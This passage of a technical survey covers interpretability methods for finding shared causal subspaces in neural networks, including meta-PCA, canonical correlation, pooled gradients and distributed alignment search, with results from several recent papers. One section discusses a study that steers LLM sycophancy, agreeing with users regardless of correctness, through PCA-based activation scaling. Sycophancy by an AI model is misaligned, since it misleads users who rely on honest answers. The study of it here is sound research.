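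In the same example, suppose that each run's inputs differ only along that run's direction dᵢ and the output depends only on it. To first order, swapping along u recovers a fraction of the effect equal to the squared cosine between u and dᵢ. The average direction recovers all of the effect in the run at 60 degrees but only a quarter in each of the other two, for an average of ½. The plane recovers all of it in all three runs. Under these assumptions, uᵀAu equals the average recovered fraction, so meta-PCA gives the subspace of its rank that recovers the most on average. This no longer holds if a run's direction is wrong or if the output also depends on other directions along which the inputs differ.

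### Eigenvalues expected by chance

With few runs, even unrelated directions produce eigenvalues well above 0. The eigenvalues of A sum to the average rank of the runs' subspaces, so m unrelated directions have m eigenvalues near 1/m. According to random matrix theory, these lie roughly between (1 − √(m/n))²/m and (1 + √(m/n))²/m in n dimensions. For five random directions in 512 dimensions, the range is about 0.16 to 0.24. For five random subspaces of rank 8, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.3. The table shows the eigenvalues for other arrangements of five directions.

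| Five directions | Eigenvalues of A |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, in 512 dimensions | five between about 0.16 and 0.24 |
| Cosine of 0.3 between every pair | 0.44, then 0.14 four times |
| Cosine of 0.9 between every pair | 0.92, then 0.02 four times |
| Evenly spread over one plane | 0.5 twice, then 0 three times |

More runs make the distinction clearer. Twenty directions spread evenly over a plane still have two eigenvalues of 0.5, while twenty unrelated directions have twenty eigenvalues near 0.05. Meta-PCA can therefore distinguish a small shared subspace from unrelated mechanisms, while pairwise cosines alone may not.

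Some real directions have eigenvalues no higher than chance. If four of five runs return one direction and the fifth returns a perpendicular one, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. The second is at the chance level, even if the fifth run's direction has a large causal effect in that run. An eigenvalue measures how widely a direction recurs across runs, so a low eigenvalue is not evidence that the direction is noise.

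### Choosing the rank and weighting the runs

One can start by keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are above the range for random subspaces of the same rank. There should also be a clear gap after the last eigenvalue kept. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, small changes in the data can swap or mix their eigenvectors, so one should keep both or neither. Fujioka's test for whether the leading components of two groups span the same subspace has the same restriction. It is meaningful only if the last component included has a clearly larger variance than the first one excluded.

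Fujioka applied the test to four skull measurements of 82 male and 60 female voles. The statistic for the first two components was 0.17, below the value of about 0.88 expected for identical subspaces, so there was no evidence that the subspaces differed. But the test assumes normally distributed data and far more observations than variables. Activations with hundreds or thousands of entries often meet neither condition. Simulated random subspaces are a simpler reference.

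With one direction from each of m runs, a subspace of dimension k = m can always contain every direction, so the fit to the runs used for pooling cannot determine k. Instead, one can leave out a run, build the subspace from the others, and measure the fraction of the causal effect it recovers in the run left out. If increasing k does not raise this fraction, the extra directions are not shared and may carry other features.

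The plain average gives every run the same weight. This is a poor choice if some runs have much less data, because their directions are noisier, and it can mislead if the runs are not independent. If four runs use paraphrases of one prompt and a fifth uses another kind of prompt, the first kind gets 80% of the weight. Unequal weights that sum to 1 can replace 1/m, for example so that the paraphrases together count as one run. Runs with higher-rank subspaces also contribute more to the trace of A, and dividing each projector by its rank removes this effect. The R code for meta-analytic PCA, by Kim, Kang and Tseng (2016), weights the studies and chooses the dimension automatically by default.

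### What centring removes

Standard PCA software first subtracts the mean. This is usually harmless for activations, but for directions or differences it can remove what the runs have in common.

In the three-direction example, centring leaves one eigenvalue at ½ and reduces the other from ½ to 1/18, nearly removing the average direction of the runs. Centring does more damage when the runs' directions are similar. For example, five directions with pairwise cosines of 0.9 have one eigenvalue of 0.92 and four of 0.02. Centring removes the first and leaves the four that reflect only differences between runs.

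*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes this error in practice. Repeng is a software library for computing steering vectors, which one adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find a vector for a concept, bamdad paired the fixed prompt "Tell me about oceans." with prompts about various other words. The library's PCA option subtracted the mean difference, which was the concept, and returned the main axis of variation among the other words. At every layer, that vector had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the other prompts alone. PCA vectors from two halves of the data had cosines of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, while vectors from a plain difference of means had cosines of about 0.98.

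This error occurs only with pairs in which one side stays fixed. If both sides vary, some of the concept may survive, but centring still removes the average difference. Skipping centring or adding the average direction back to the subspace avoids the problem.

Bamdad also found that the library used a randomised algorithm for PCA without fixing its seed, so identical inputs produced different vectors. For weak or abstract concepts, vectors from repeated calls had cosine similarities of only 0.52 to 0.90. Runs can therefore disagree because of the software alone, and repeating a run on identical data would reveal this.

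### Why high variance does not imply a causal effect

If we draw two activations at random from the pooled data and call their difference Δ, the average of ΔΔᵀ is twice the covariance matrix. PCA therefore ranks a direction d by the average of (d·Δ)². This ranking does not depend on the gradient w, but the first-order effect of a swap along d does, because it equals (w·d)(d·Δ).

Suppose two inputs differ by 10 along one coordinate, where the output's gradient is 0.01, and by 1 along another, where the gradient is 1. The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the squared difference, so PCA would rank it first, but it adds only 0.1 to the output, or 9% of the total effect of 1.1.

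A swap cannot move an activation far along a direction with low variance across inputs, so it has little effect there unless the gradient is very large. Discarding the directions with the least variance is therefore usually safe, but the directions with the most variance do not necessarily have a causal effect.

Meta-PCA does not weight directions by the variance of the activations, but it can still select an irrelevant direction if all runs share it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares activations for six dimensions of metacognition, meaning a model's monitoring of its own processing. The first principal component of the six differences of means explained 68 to 97% of their variance, depending on the model. The paper attributes this component to a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. Probes trained to detect each dimension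 had nearly perpendicular directions, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06 in every model. Pooling the differences of means into one direction would therefore have mostly captured how the researchers constructed their prompts.

### What PCA subspaces recover

PCA works well under intervention when most of the variation affects the output. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, studied transformers that predict missing values in a table from the rows whose values are known. They learn from many synthetic tables and need no further training on a new one. For each of eight pairs of real datasets, the researchers ran TabPFN 2.5 on both tables with the same query rows. They then replaced the coordinates along the 64 highest-variance principal components of its 192-dimensional residual stream with those from the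 other table.

At block 12 of 24, the top 64 components transferred 85 to 95% of the effect of whole-state patching in seven of the eight pairs and 59% in the other, whose tables had 499 input features. Random subspaces of the same rank transferred 6 to 35%, and the 64 components with the least variance transferred at most 2%. Transferring half of the effect required 24 to 64 components.

These percentages overstate how far the predictions moved, because Sharma and colleagues measured the reduction in squared error relative to the other table's predictions. A prediction that moves halfway to them scores 75%. The 64 components also make up a third of the space. But the random subspaces had the same rank and were scored the same way, and the difference is large in every pair. The components were ordered by variance without using any outputs, so the ordering could not have favoured dormant directions.

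They found much smaller subspaces when they used labels to choose among the components. On sine waves, they ranked the components of a smaller network by their correlation with the wave's frequency. The top 16 of 192 components scored 0.68, on a scale where 1 is a complete transfer, while 16 random directions scored 0.06. Both scores are averages over five training seeds, and the standard deviation for the top components was 0.23. Each network had its own subspace, so the result does not show that the five networks share one.

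In language models, the components with the most variance often encode format. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and set intersection, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. In each of five language models, they averaged each concept's activations over all forms and examples, ran PCA on the 18 averages and kept ten components. The averaging removes much of the variation due to form, so the resulting subspace mainly distinguishes concepts.

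They then ran a model on a concept in one form and replaced the ten coordinates with those from the same concept in another form. Of the ten most probable next tokens, 90 to 96% stayed the same, compared with 60 to 74% when they replaced ten ordinary PCA components and 44 to 56% when they patched the whole state. This suggests that ordinary PCA had selected components that encode the form, and that transferring them disturbs the output.

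A high overlap does not show how much of the causal effect the subspace carries, though, because both inputs express the same concept. A successful swap should change nothing, but neither should a swap along directions the model does not use. Ten random directions scored about 99%, higher than the concept subspace. Measuring the causal effect would require swapping between different concepts and checking whether the output follows the source. All five reported overlaps for the concept subspace also lie above their 95% confidence intervals, so the exact values are uncertain.

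Removing the subspace changed the models' output, which is some evidence that they use it. Yuan and Su measured the change in the next-token distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Removing the ten concept directions produced a divergence of 0.05 to 0.43. Removing five directions that distinguish the forms produced 0.70 to 2.02, so at the positions tested, the output depended more on the form than on the concept.

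Even a large PCA subspace may not be enough to control a behaviour. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. They ran PCA on the activation differences between 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts and kept 100 or 150 components. While the model generated an answer, they multiplied the part of the activation inside the subspace by β² and the rest by β. Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between β and the share of honest answers averaged 0.92. The correlation fell to −0.21 when they kept only the subspace part and to 0.18 when they kept only the rest.

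Chen and colleagues suggest that the subspace mixes sycophancy with noise and that the part outside it compensates. The subspace's main directions favour words such as "reasoning" and "indeed", but also fragments of program code. Centring may have contributed, since they subtracted the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts before PCA. The correlation is also sensitive to the amount of scaling, and fell from 0.92 to 0.32 when they used β^1.5 instead of β² inside the subspace. With the subspace part alone, large β left some models giving almost no honest or sycophantic answers. The low correlation therefore partly reflects damage to the model and does not measure how much of sycophancy lies outside the subspace.

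PCA can also be a first step in finding the causal direction. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how strongly a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". They computed 2,200 steering vectors from sentences with 22 verbs, ran PCA on them and kept 50 components. Within these components, they fitted a regression that predicts the verb's preference and moved each vector along the resulting direction. In Llama-2-13B, verbs with a stronger preference for one construction normally shifted the model further toward it. Reversing the preference in the vectors reversed this relationship, and setting the preference to the same value for all verbs nearly eliminated the differences between them.

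Here the direction came from the regression, and PCA only restricted the regression to 50 components. Without that restriction, a regression on 5,120 coordinates with only 22 distinct target values could fit accidental patterns in the vectors. Zhou and colleagues describe PCA as a practical safeguard against this and note that one could also fit the regression in the original space. The effect did not differ significantly whether they edited only the component with the largest regression coefficient, the top five, or all 50.

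## Shared subspaces from canonical correlation and pooled gradients

Meta-PCA uses only the angles between the runs' directions. Canonical correlation instead compares the runs item by item, and pooled gradients take the output into account.

### How generalised canonical correlation works

Suppose we give a network the same n items under several prompts, such as the same nouns in different question formats. The activations from prompt i, minus their mean, form a matrix Xᵢ with one row per item. A direction w then gives each item a score, the corresponding entry of Xᵢw. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) chooses one direction for each of two prompts so that the two lists of scores correlate as strongly as possible. Generalised CCA (GCCA) extends this to any number of prompts and to r directions per prompt by minimising

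Σᵢ ‖G − XᵢWᵢ‖², subject to GᵀG = I.

Each row of G contains r consensus scores for one item, and the columns of Wᵢ are the directions for prompt i. For a fixed G, ordinary least-squares regression gives Wᵢ. Substituting this solution shows that the columns of G are the leading eigenvectors of the sum of the projectors Xᵢ(XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹Xᵢᵀ. Meta-PCA also sums projectors, but its projectors act on activations, while these act on lists of n scores.

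GCCA does not need a common coordinate system, since rotating one prompt's activations leaves that prompt's projector unchanged. But it returns a separate set of directions for each prompt. If a network stores a feature y as (y, 0) under one prompt and as (0, y) under another, GCCA finds (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, with a perfect correlation. Swapping along (1, 0) would still have no effect under the second prompt.

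GCCA also doesn't take the network's output into account. A noun's length is the same under every prompt, so GCCA may find a direction for length even if the network doesn't use it. If the number of items is less than or equal to the number of dimensions, each prompt's activations can usually reproduce any list of scores with mean zero, which makes every correlation perfect. To guard against this, researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of XᵢᵀXᵢ and compare the eigenvalues with those from shuffled items.

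### A conceptual subspace in Llama-3.1 70B

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied GCCA across layers instead of prompts and compared the prompts afterwards. In its main task, a reverse dictionary, the prompt lists up to 48 demonstrations, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", and ends with a new description and an arrow. The activations came from this final arrow, where the model predicts the word, and the concepts came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. With 24 demonstrations, Llama-3.1 70B gave the right word 88% of the time.

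They extracted the subspace as follows.

1. Run PCA at each layer and keep enough components for 95% of the variance. These subspaces changed quickly in the first 36 to 40 layers and overlapped strongly after that.
2. Run GCCA on layers 38 to 79, treating each layer as a run.
3. Shuffle the concepts separately in each layer, recompute the eigenvalues, and repeat this 500 times. Keep the components whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. This left about 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions.
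4. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span each layer's directions, which gives one projector per layer.

To test the subspace, they corrupted a prompt by replacing the demonstrations' descriptions, the demonstrations' words or the final description with mismatched text. They then restored only the subspace component from the intact prompt, one layer at a time. This recovered up to 91% of the lost log probability of the correct word when the descriptions were wrong, 88% when the words were wrong and 98% when the final description was wrong. All three peaks were at layers 40 to 42 and were far above the results for random subspaces of the same rank. The percentages are fractions of the total effect, so they don't measure the subspace's share of the effect of patching the whole state.

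Removing the subspace lowered the log probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cut the probability to less than 37% of its original value. Performance did not collapse, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has other ways to reach the answer. It may use the earlier tokens, whose activations they left intact. Deleting the roughly 7,000 dimensions outside the subspace hardly affected performance, except in the final layers.

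The random subspaces are a weak control, because a random subspace of rank 1,180 contains on average only 14% of the squared length of any change. The centred activations of 1,854 concepts span at most 1,853 dimensions, so the GCCA subspace covers at least 64% of the dimensions in which the concepts differ. Many other large subspaces of that span might also do well, and PCA components of the same rank would be a harder control. The 98% for a corrupted final description is the least surprising result, because the two activations in that case differ only as those of two concepts do. GCCA subspaces with 64 to 1,024 dimensions also beat random ones of equal rank, although they recovered less than the rank-1,180 subspace.

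The rank also complicates comparisons between models. Xu and colleagues found weaker effects in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5-3B random subspaces often matched or outperformed the GCCA subspace. They conclude that smaller models rely less on a well-defined conceptual subspace. However, the subspace in Qwen2.5-3B had 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, so a random subspace of that rank contains three-quarters of any change. The subspace had 31% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B and 14% in the 70B model. Some of the apparent effect of scale may therefore come from the width of the activations.

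### Transfer between demonstration sets

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the subspace works across prompts with different demonstrations. Let W₁ and W₂ be the bases found at one layer with two demonstration sets, and let h₁(a) and h₂(a) be the activations for concept a. Using some of the concepts, they fitted an orthogonal matrix Q that maps coordinates in the first subspace to coordinates in the second. For two concepts a and b that they had not used for the fit, they replaced h₂(b) with

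h₂(b) + W₂QW₁ᵀ(h₁(a) − h₁(b)).

If the transfer works, the model should now answer a instead of b. At layer 44, the log odds of a over b rose by 17.1, close to the effect of a patch within one demonstration set and far above that of random subspaces. At layer 78, they still rose by 10.4. Results were similar for other tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities.

The map worked on new concepts, so the concepts must be arranged similarly relative to one another under both demonstration sets. The experiment used a separate subspace for each demonstration set and fitted a map for each pair of sets. This is a weaker kind of sharing than a shared causal subspace, as defined here, which requires one subspace that works in every run without a map.

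The map may be partly an artefact, though, because Xu and colleagues ran GCCA separately for each demonstration set, and GCCA can return two differently rotated bases of the same subspace. In that case Q would equal W₂ᵀW₁, and the formula would reduce to adding the projected difference directly. Repeating the transfer with W₂ᵀW₁ in place of the fitted Q would show whether the map is necessary. The subspaces overlapped more as the number of demonstrations rose to 24, so they may share at least some directions in the strict sense. At rank 2,048 the agreement between demonstration sets was much weaker, perhaps because 1,854 concepts cannot determine that many directions.

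### Pooling gradients

Unlike PCA, the pooled-gradient method uses the output's gradient w, but it does not use the difference Δ between inputs. It computes w for many inputs, makes these gradients the columns of a matrix, and takes the matrix's leading left singular vectors. Among all subspaces of the same rank, the one spanned by these vectors captures the most of the gradients' total squared length.

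In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a version of this for outputs with many values. They studied nine time-series foundation models, networks that forecast new series of numbers without further training. They generated pairs of histories that had the same random noise but differed in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. The predictable difference between the two continuations, r, is the change a correct forecast would show.

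Each forecast has 16 values, so the derivative with respect to the activation is a matrix J with 16 rows, one gradient per value. Many changes to the activation could produce r. Yang and colleagues define the local causal direction v as the one that minimises

‖Jv − r‖² + λ‖v‖²,

where a small λ prevents very large edits. The solution is v = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r. If the output is a single value and λ is negligible, v is parallel to the gradient. For example, if w = (3, 4) and the output should rise by 10, then v = (1.2, 1.6).

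Since J is only a linear approximation, they added a scaled version of v to the activation and ran the rest of the network. They measured the gain, which is 1 if the part of the forecast change that follows the shape of r has the right size. The median gain across 63 combinations of model and parameter was 1.00, partly because they chose the layers and step sizes to bring the gain close to 1.

They then pooled the local directions from 16,384 pairs by singular value decomposition. The rank k90 is the smallest power of two for which projecting the directions onto that many leading singular vectors preserves at least 90% of the gain. Its median was 16, or 0.26% of the dimensions they edited. On new pairs, the projected edits had a median gain of 0.93.

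A control suggests that this small subspace is not specific to the parameter. When the researchers gave each input the target r of another input, the median k90 was also 16, and k90 was the same as with the correct targets in 51 of 63 cases. One reason may be that v is always a combination of the 16 rows of J. If J hardly varied between inputs, 16 dimensions would be enough for any target. This is probably not the full explanation, because lengthening the forecast from 8 to 64 values in further runs raised the median k90 only from 24 to 64.

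### Knowing where to move in the subspace

Projecting v onto the subspace still requires v, which Yang and colleagues calculate from the correct answer. To see whether the network's own state contains this information, they trained a linear regression to predict v's coordinates in the subspace from the unmodified activation. The predicted edits had a median gain of 0.58. Moving every input along the average direction gave 0.23, even with the length of each move matched to v. The subspace therefore contains nearly all of the required edit, but the regression only partly recovers its coordinates. In a separate test on parameter values outside the training range, the gain of the predicted edits fell to 0.16.

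In an interchange intervention, the coordinates come from the source activation instead. In these models, such an intervention would supply little of the required edit. When the history changed, only 1.1% of the squared length of the activation change lay in the shared subspace, and the change had a median cosine of 0.028 with v. Yang and colleagues also report that 99.6% of the squared length lay in directions to which the forecast does not respond, to first order. Even a random change would have about 99% or more of its squared length in such directions, because the 16 gradients span at most 16 of several thousand dimensions.

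The gap was large in Timer-XL, one of the nine models. A linear probe recovered the slope of a trend from its activations almost perfectly, but when the slope increased, the forecast changed in the opposite direction, with a gain of −0.82 relative to a reference forecaster that knew the type of series. Edits with predicted coordinates had a gain of 0.90, so the later layers could produce the right response, but the change in the input did not trigger it.

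A gain of 0.93 compares the edit with the correct forecast, so it differs from a recovered fraction, which compares a swap with the network's own response. Yang and colleagues note that an effective edit does not establish that the model normally uses the direction. Like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, these directions can affect the output even if the inputs hardly differ along them.

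### Does each text use its own subspace?

*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024), an informal forum analysis of Llama 3 8B, found no sign of a shared subspace. For each text, tailcalled combined the activations from all layers and tokens and computed their singular vectors. Then tailcalled restricted what every layer adds to the residual stream to the leading k vectors and found the smallest k that kept the text as probable as before. One text needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the average over four texts was roughly 64% of the dimensions. The overlap between each pair of subspaces was within about 1% of that expected for random subspaces.

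The comparison would miss a small shared core because the subspaces are so large. Suppose two texts each use 2,600 dimensions, of which 112 are the same and the rest are random. Their expected overlap would be only 0.9% higher than that of two entirely random subspaces. *DecodeShare* found 112 shared directions in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two results are compatible.

tailcalled also pooled the subspaces of 1,291 texts that the model had generated without a prompt. This is equivalent to meta-PCA, and the eigenvalues of the average projector ranged from about 0.48 to about 1. For 1,291 independent random subspaces, they would fall within a band at most 0.06 wide. The larger sample therefore contradicts the idea that each text uses a random subspace, since some directions recur in almost every text. tailcalled drew attention to the other end of the range, where even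 the least-used dimension appears in about half of the texts, and concluded that the model has no dimensions reserved for one subject.

It is unclear what the recurring directions do. They could reflect the mean activation, which tailcalled did not subtract and which could appear in every text's subspace, or the subject matter, since most of the generated texts were mathematics problems. Combining all layers may also have obscured structure, as tailcalled acknowledges. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the directions for the same consensus scores changed gradually from layer to layer, so combining layers would make the subspace larger than it is at any one layer.

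### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

*DecodeShare* found 112 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that each accounted for at least 0.1% of the retained variance in all eight tasks, while shuffled data produced almost no such directions. Unlike tailcalled, the researchers did not look for all the dimensions that a text needs, and they analysed each layer separately.

They also compared directions computed from the last token of the prompt with directions computed from the tokens the model generates. They removed 48 directions at layer 10 during generation and measured accuracy on seven question-answering tasks. Removing the generated-token directions lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average. Removing the last-prompt-token directions raised it by 0.2 points, about the same as removing random directions. When the generated-token directions were removed, accuracy on QASC, a set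 of science questions with eight options, fell from 48.9% to 13.7%, close to guessing, but accuracy on StrategyQA did not fall.

This does not undermine Xu and colleagues' tests, because they estimated their subspace and intervened at the same position, the last prompt token, where the model was about to produce the answer. But their subspace may not work on tokens the model generates later. Anyone pooling prompts should therefore collect activations at the positions where they intend to swap the subspace.

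In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the shared directions reduced accuracy on the CommonsenseQA questions from 51.7% to 21.7%. Removing 1,843 other directions with about the same total squared length left accuracy at 54.0%, so the size of the removed component does not explain the loss.

The researchers also put the shared component back after removing it. Doing this throughout generation corrected every error that the removal had caused, but this result is uninformative because putting the component back restores the original activation exactly. In a more useful test, they replaced the removed component with one from a different question that the model had answered correctly. On a set of algebra questions, this corrected about as many errors as restoring the question's own component, even though the two questions could have different answers.

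The shared component therefore seems to carry something the model needs for many questions, but not the answer to any particular one. This fits with its directions being associated with line breaks, digits and the wording that introduces an answer. Swapping the component between two questions would probably leave the answers unchanged, even though removing it can reduce accuracy to chance.

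## Distributed alignment search trained on many prompts at once

Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes the swap part of its search for a subspace, whereas PCA, canonical correlation and pooled gradients find the subspace first and use the swap only to test it.

### The procedure

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method, a six-step search, to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and told the model to answer "Yes" if the amount lay between the prices and "No" otherwise.

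1. State a causal hypothesis, meaning a small program with named variables that would solve the task. One of theirs has a variable L, which is true if the amount is above the lower price. The program outputs "Yes" if L is true and the amount is also below the upper price.
2. Build pairs of inputs with predicted outputs. Let the base have prices of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source prices of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. L is false in the base and true in the source. If the base receives the source's L, the program outputs "Yes", because 1.50 is below 7.50.
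3. Choose a layer and token position, freeze the network's weights, and start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying an activation by R expresses it in rotated coordinates.
4. Replace the first k entries of Rb with those of Rs, rotate back with Rᵀ, and let the network finish its run. If the first k rows of R become the columns of P, the new activation is b + PPᵀ(s − b), as before.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log probability of the predicted output. Follow its gradient back through the frozen network and update R, keeping it orthogonal.
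6. After training, measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

Only the first k rows of R affect the swap, so the implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains just those rows. For a single direction in Alpaca, this means training 4,096 entries instead of all 16.8 million in R.

In the price example, the correct answer to both inputs is "No", but the predicted output after the swap is "Yes". Patching the whole state at a complete cut would reproduce the source's "No", so the swap can succeed only if the subspace separates L from the rest of the activation. This is a stricter test than swapping between "The key" and "The keys", where the predicted output is the source's own output.

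Wu and colleagues compared four hypotheses this way. At the best layer and position, IIA was 0.90 for L alone, 0.86 for a program with one variable for each price limit, 0.70 for a program that uses the midpoint between the limits, and 0.72 for one that treats the two limits as a single variable. Random rotations gave about 0.5 for the first two programs and 0.6 for the others. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly.

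### Disagreement as training error

If the training pairs come from many prompts, DAS pools those prompts. The total loss is

loss(P) = Σ over prompts Σ over pairs −log p(predicted output after swapping P),

and a single P has to serve every pair. Meta-PCA starts with one direction per run and measures the angles between them. In pooled DAS no prompt has a direction of its own, so any disagreement between prompts remains as loss that training cannot remove.

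Suppose the network stores a feature along (1, 0) under prompt A and along (0, 1) under prompt B. Under each prompt, the inputs differ only along that prompt's direction, and only that direction affects the output. As in the earlier example, z is −4 on the base input and +6 on the source input. Swapping along a direction at angle φ to the first axis raises z by 10cos²φ under A and by 10sin²φ under B. With two possible answers, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

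| Subspace swapped | z under A | z under B | Mean loss | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +6 | −4 | 2.01 | 50% |
| (0.707, 0.707) | +1 | +1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| the whole plane | +6 | +6 | 0.002 | 100% |

A rank-1 search therefore finds the compromise in the second row, which has perfect IIA but only half the total effect under either prompt. If z ran from −6 to +4 instead, the same compromise would leave z at −1 under both prompts, and IIA would be 0. IIA can therefore understate or overstate how differently the two prompts place the feature, depending on the value of z in the base run.

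The loss is more informative, but a poor choice of layer or a wrong hypothesis can also make it high. To check for these causes, one can train a separate subspace for each prompt at the same site. In the example, each separate search reaches a loss of 0.002, so the pooled search's loss of 0.31 must come from combining the prompts. Raising the rank to 2 removes the high loss.

Separate searches also make it possible to measure angles again. Feucht and colleagues did this for their four arithmetic tasks and found that, between about layers 16 and 20, the subspaces for the answer overlapped far more than random 16-dimensional subspaces do.

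The result also depends on whether base and source come from the same prompt. If a feature's coordinate runs from −1 to 1 under one prompt and from 9 to 11 under another, swaps can work within each prompt but fail between them. Wu and colleagues usually paired inputs with different prices, so their subspace had to carry L in a form that did not depend on the prices.

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) pools prompts even more explicitly. For a task with three hidden variables, the researchers trained one projection per variable on all combinations of its old value, its new value and the question asked. They tested it on pairs of values held out from training. Changing a hidden variable sometimes leaves the answer unchanged, so they rescaled IIA to (IIA − baseline)/(1 − baseline), where the baseline is the accuracy without any swap. An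 IIA of 0.90 with a baseline of 0.60 becomes 0.75.

### Boundless DAS and the choice of rank

In ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses k. The simplest approach is to train at several ranks and compare the results. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a brute-force search, with 10,000 swaps for training and 1,000 for validation and testing. But an activation with 1,024 entries has 1,024 possible ranks, which is too many to try.

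Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the rank along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight

mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((c − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and replaces the fraction mᵢ of that coordinate with the source's value. Training adjusts the boundaries a and c while lowering the temperature β from 50 to 0.1. With boundaries at 0 and 200, coordinate 100 starts with a weight of 0.78 and coordinate 300 with 0.12. By the end, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final test, the researchers round all weights to 0 or 1, which turns the swap into an ordinary subspace swap.

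In the successful searches on Alpaca, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096. L is either true or false, so one dimension could be enough in principle, and the learned rank, though sufficient, may not be the smallest possible.

Much smaller subspaces often do best in sweeps over fixed ranks. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for a subspace that encodes whether an answer is correct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best rank was between 1 and 5 in all five models, and four of them did worse at rank 32. Extra dimensions can hurt because swapping them also transfers other differences between the inputs, and because a larger subspace can overfit the training pairs.

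The best rank may also differ between the runs being pooled. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared ranks 16, 22 and 32 on addition and subtraction, with the numbers given as text or as images, and then used 22 for all four combinations. It started each search at a random subspace within the principal components that explain 90% of the variance, which kept the starting point away from directions where the activations hardly vary.

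### Agreement between repeated searches

Changing only the random start of a search sometimes has little effect on the direction it finds. Hindupur and colleagues trained the direction for the first of two numbers in Qwen2.5-7B twice, from different random starts. For two-digit numbers, the two directions had an absolute cosine of 0.99, and both reached an IIA of 0.94. For three-digit numbers, the cosine was 0.82, with IIAs of 0.86 and 0.80. A cosine of 0.82 is far above the chance level of less than 0.02, but swapping along one direction would move the coordinate along the other only 67% of the way.

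Most studies compare scores across seeds, but not the directions found. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts in which something has different values in different settings, such as inside a painting, and tested whether a swap makes the model output the other value. One-dimensional DAS succeeded 96% of the time on average over three seeds (range 88 to 100%), compared with 59% for the difference of means and 56% for random directions. Raising the rank from 1 to 2 improved a reported score from 0.883 to 0.967, but this gain is smaller than the spread between seeds at rank 1, so comparing ranks requires several seeds at each rank.

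Wu and colleagues trained every subspace from three seeds and reported the best, since gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a good subspace exists, but it doesn't show whether the three searches found the same one.

Even identical seeds do not guarantee identical results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) evaluates scores meant to detect swaps that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. When the researchers reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different graphics processor, the detection performance of several scores changed by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to differences in the DAS optimisation and in the singular vectors.

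Searches can also disagree because several subspaces are equally good. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) gives a toy network in which the same variable could be aligned with either of two hidden units, depending on the basis. A limited set of interventions may fit both alignments equally well, although also intervening on a third unit would distinguish them. In the two-prompt example, the directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) have the same loss under both prompts because only the squares of the entries matter. At rank 1, two seeds could therefore return perpendicular directions that are both optimal, but at rank 2 both would return the same plane. A low cosine between seeds may therefore mean that the rank is too small.

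### Transfer to new inputs

DAS can memorise its training pairs. With 16 examples, a search by Hindupur and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but only 0.688 on new ones, so they used 128. New pairs from the same template are still an easier test of a pooled subspace than new kinds of prompt.

The subspaces in Alpaca passed several such tests. Wu and colleagues trained one on prompts with prices of 5.49 and 8.49 and tested it on prompts with 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the old prices and 0.95 on the new ones. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" before the instruction and when they replaced "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False". With the replaced words, the subspaces worked less well in the final layers at the last token, where the model had probably begun to prepare the particular word it would output.

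These tests also exposed a false positive. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised network with Alpaca's architecture. The network solved almost none of the problems, but at some positions the trained subspace still reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score. Intervening on the subspace made the network output "yes" or "no", and another search found a way to make it output "dog" or "give". The trained subspace's IIA fell to 0 on every transfer test.

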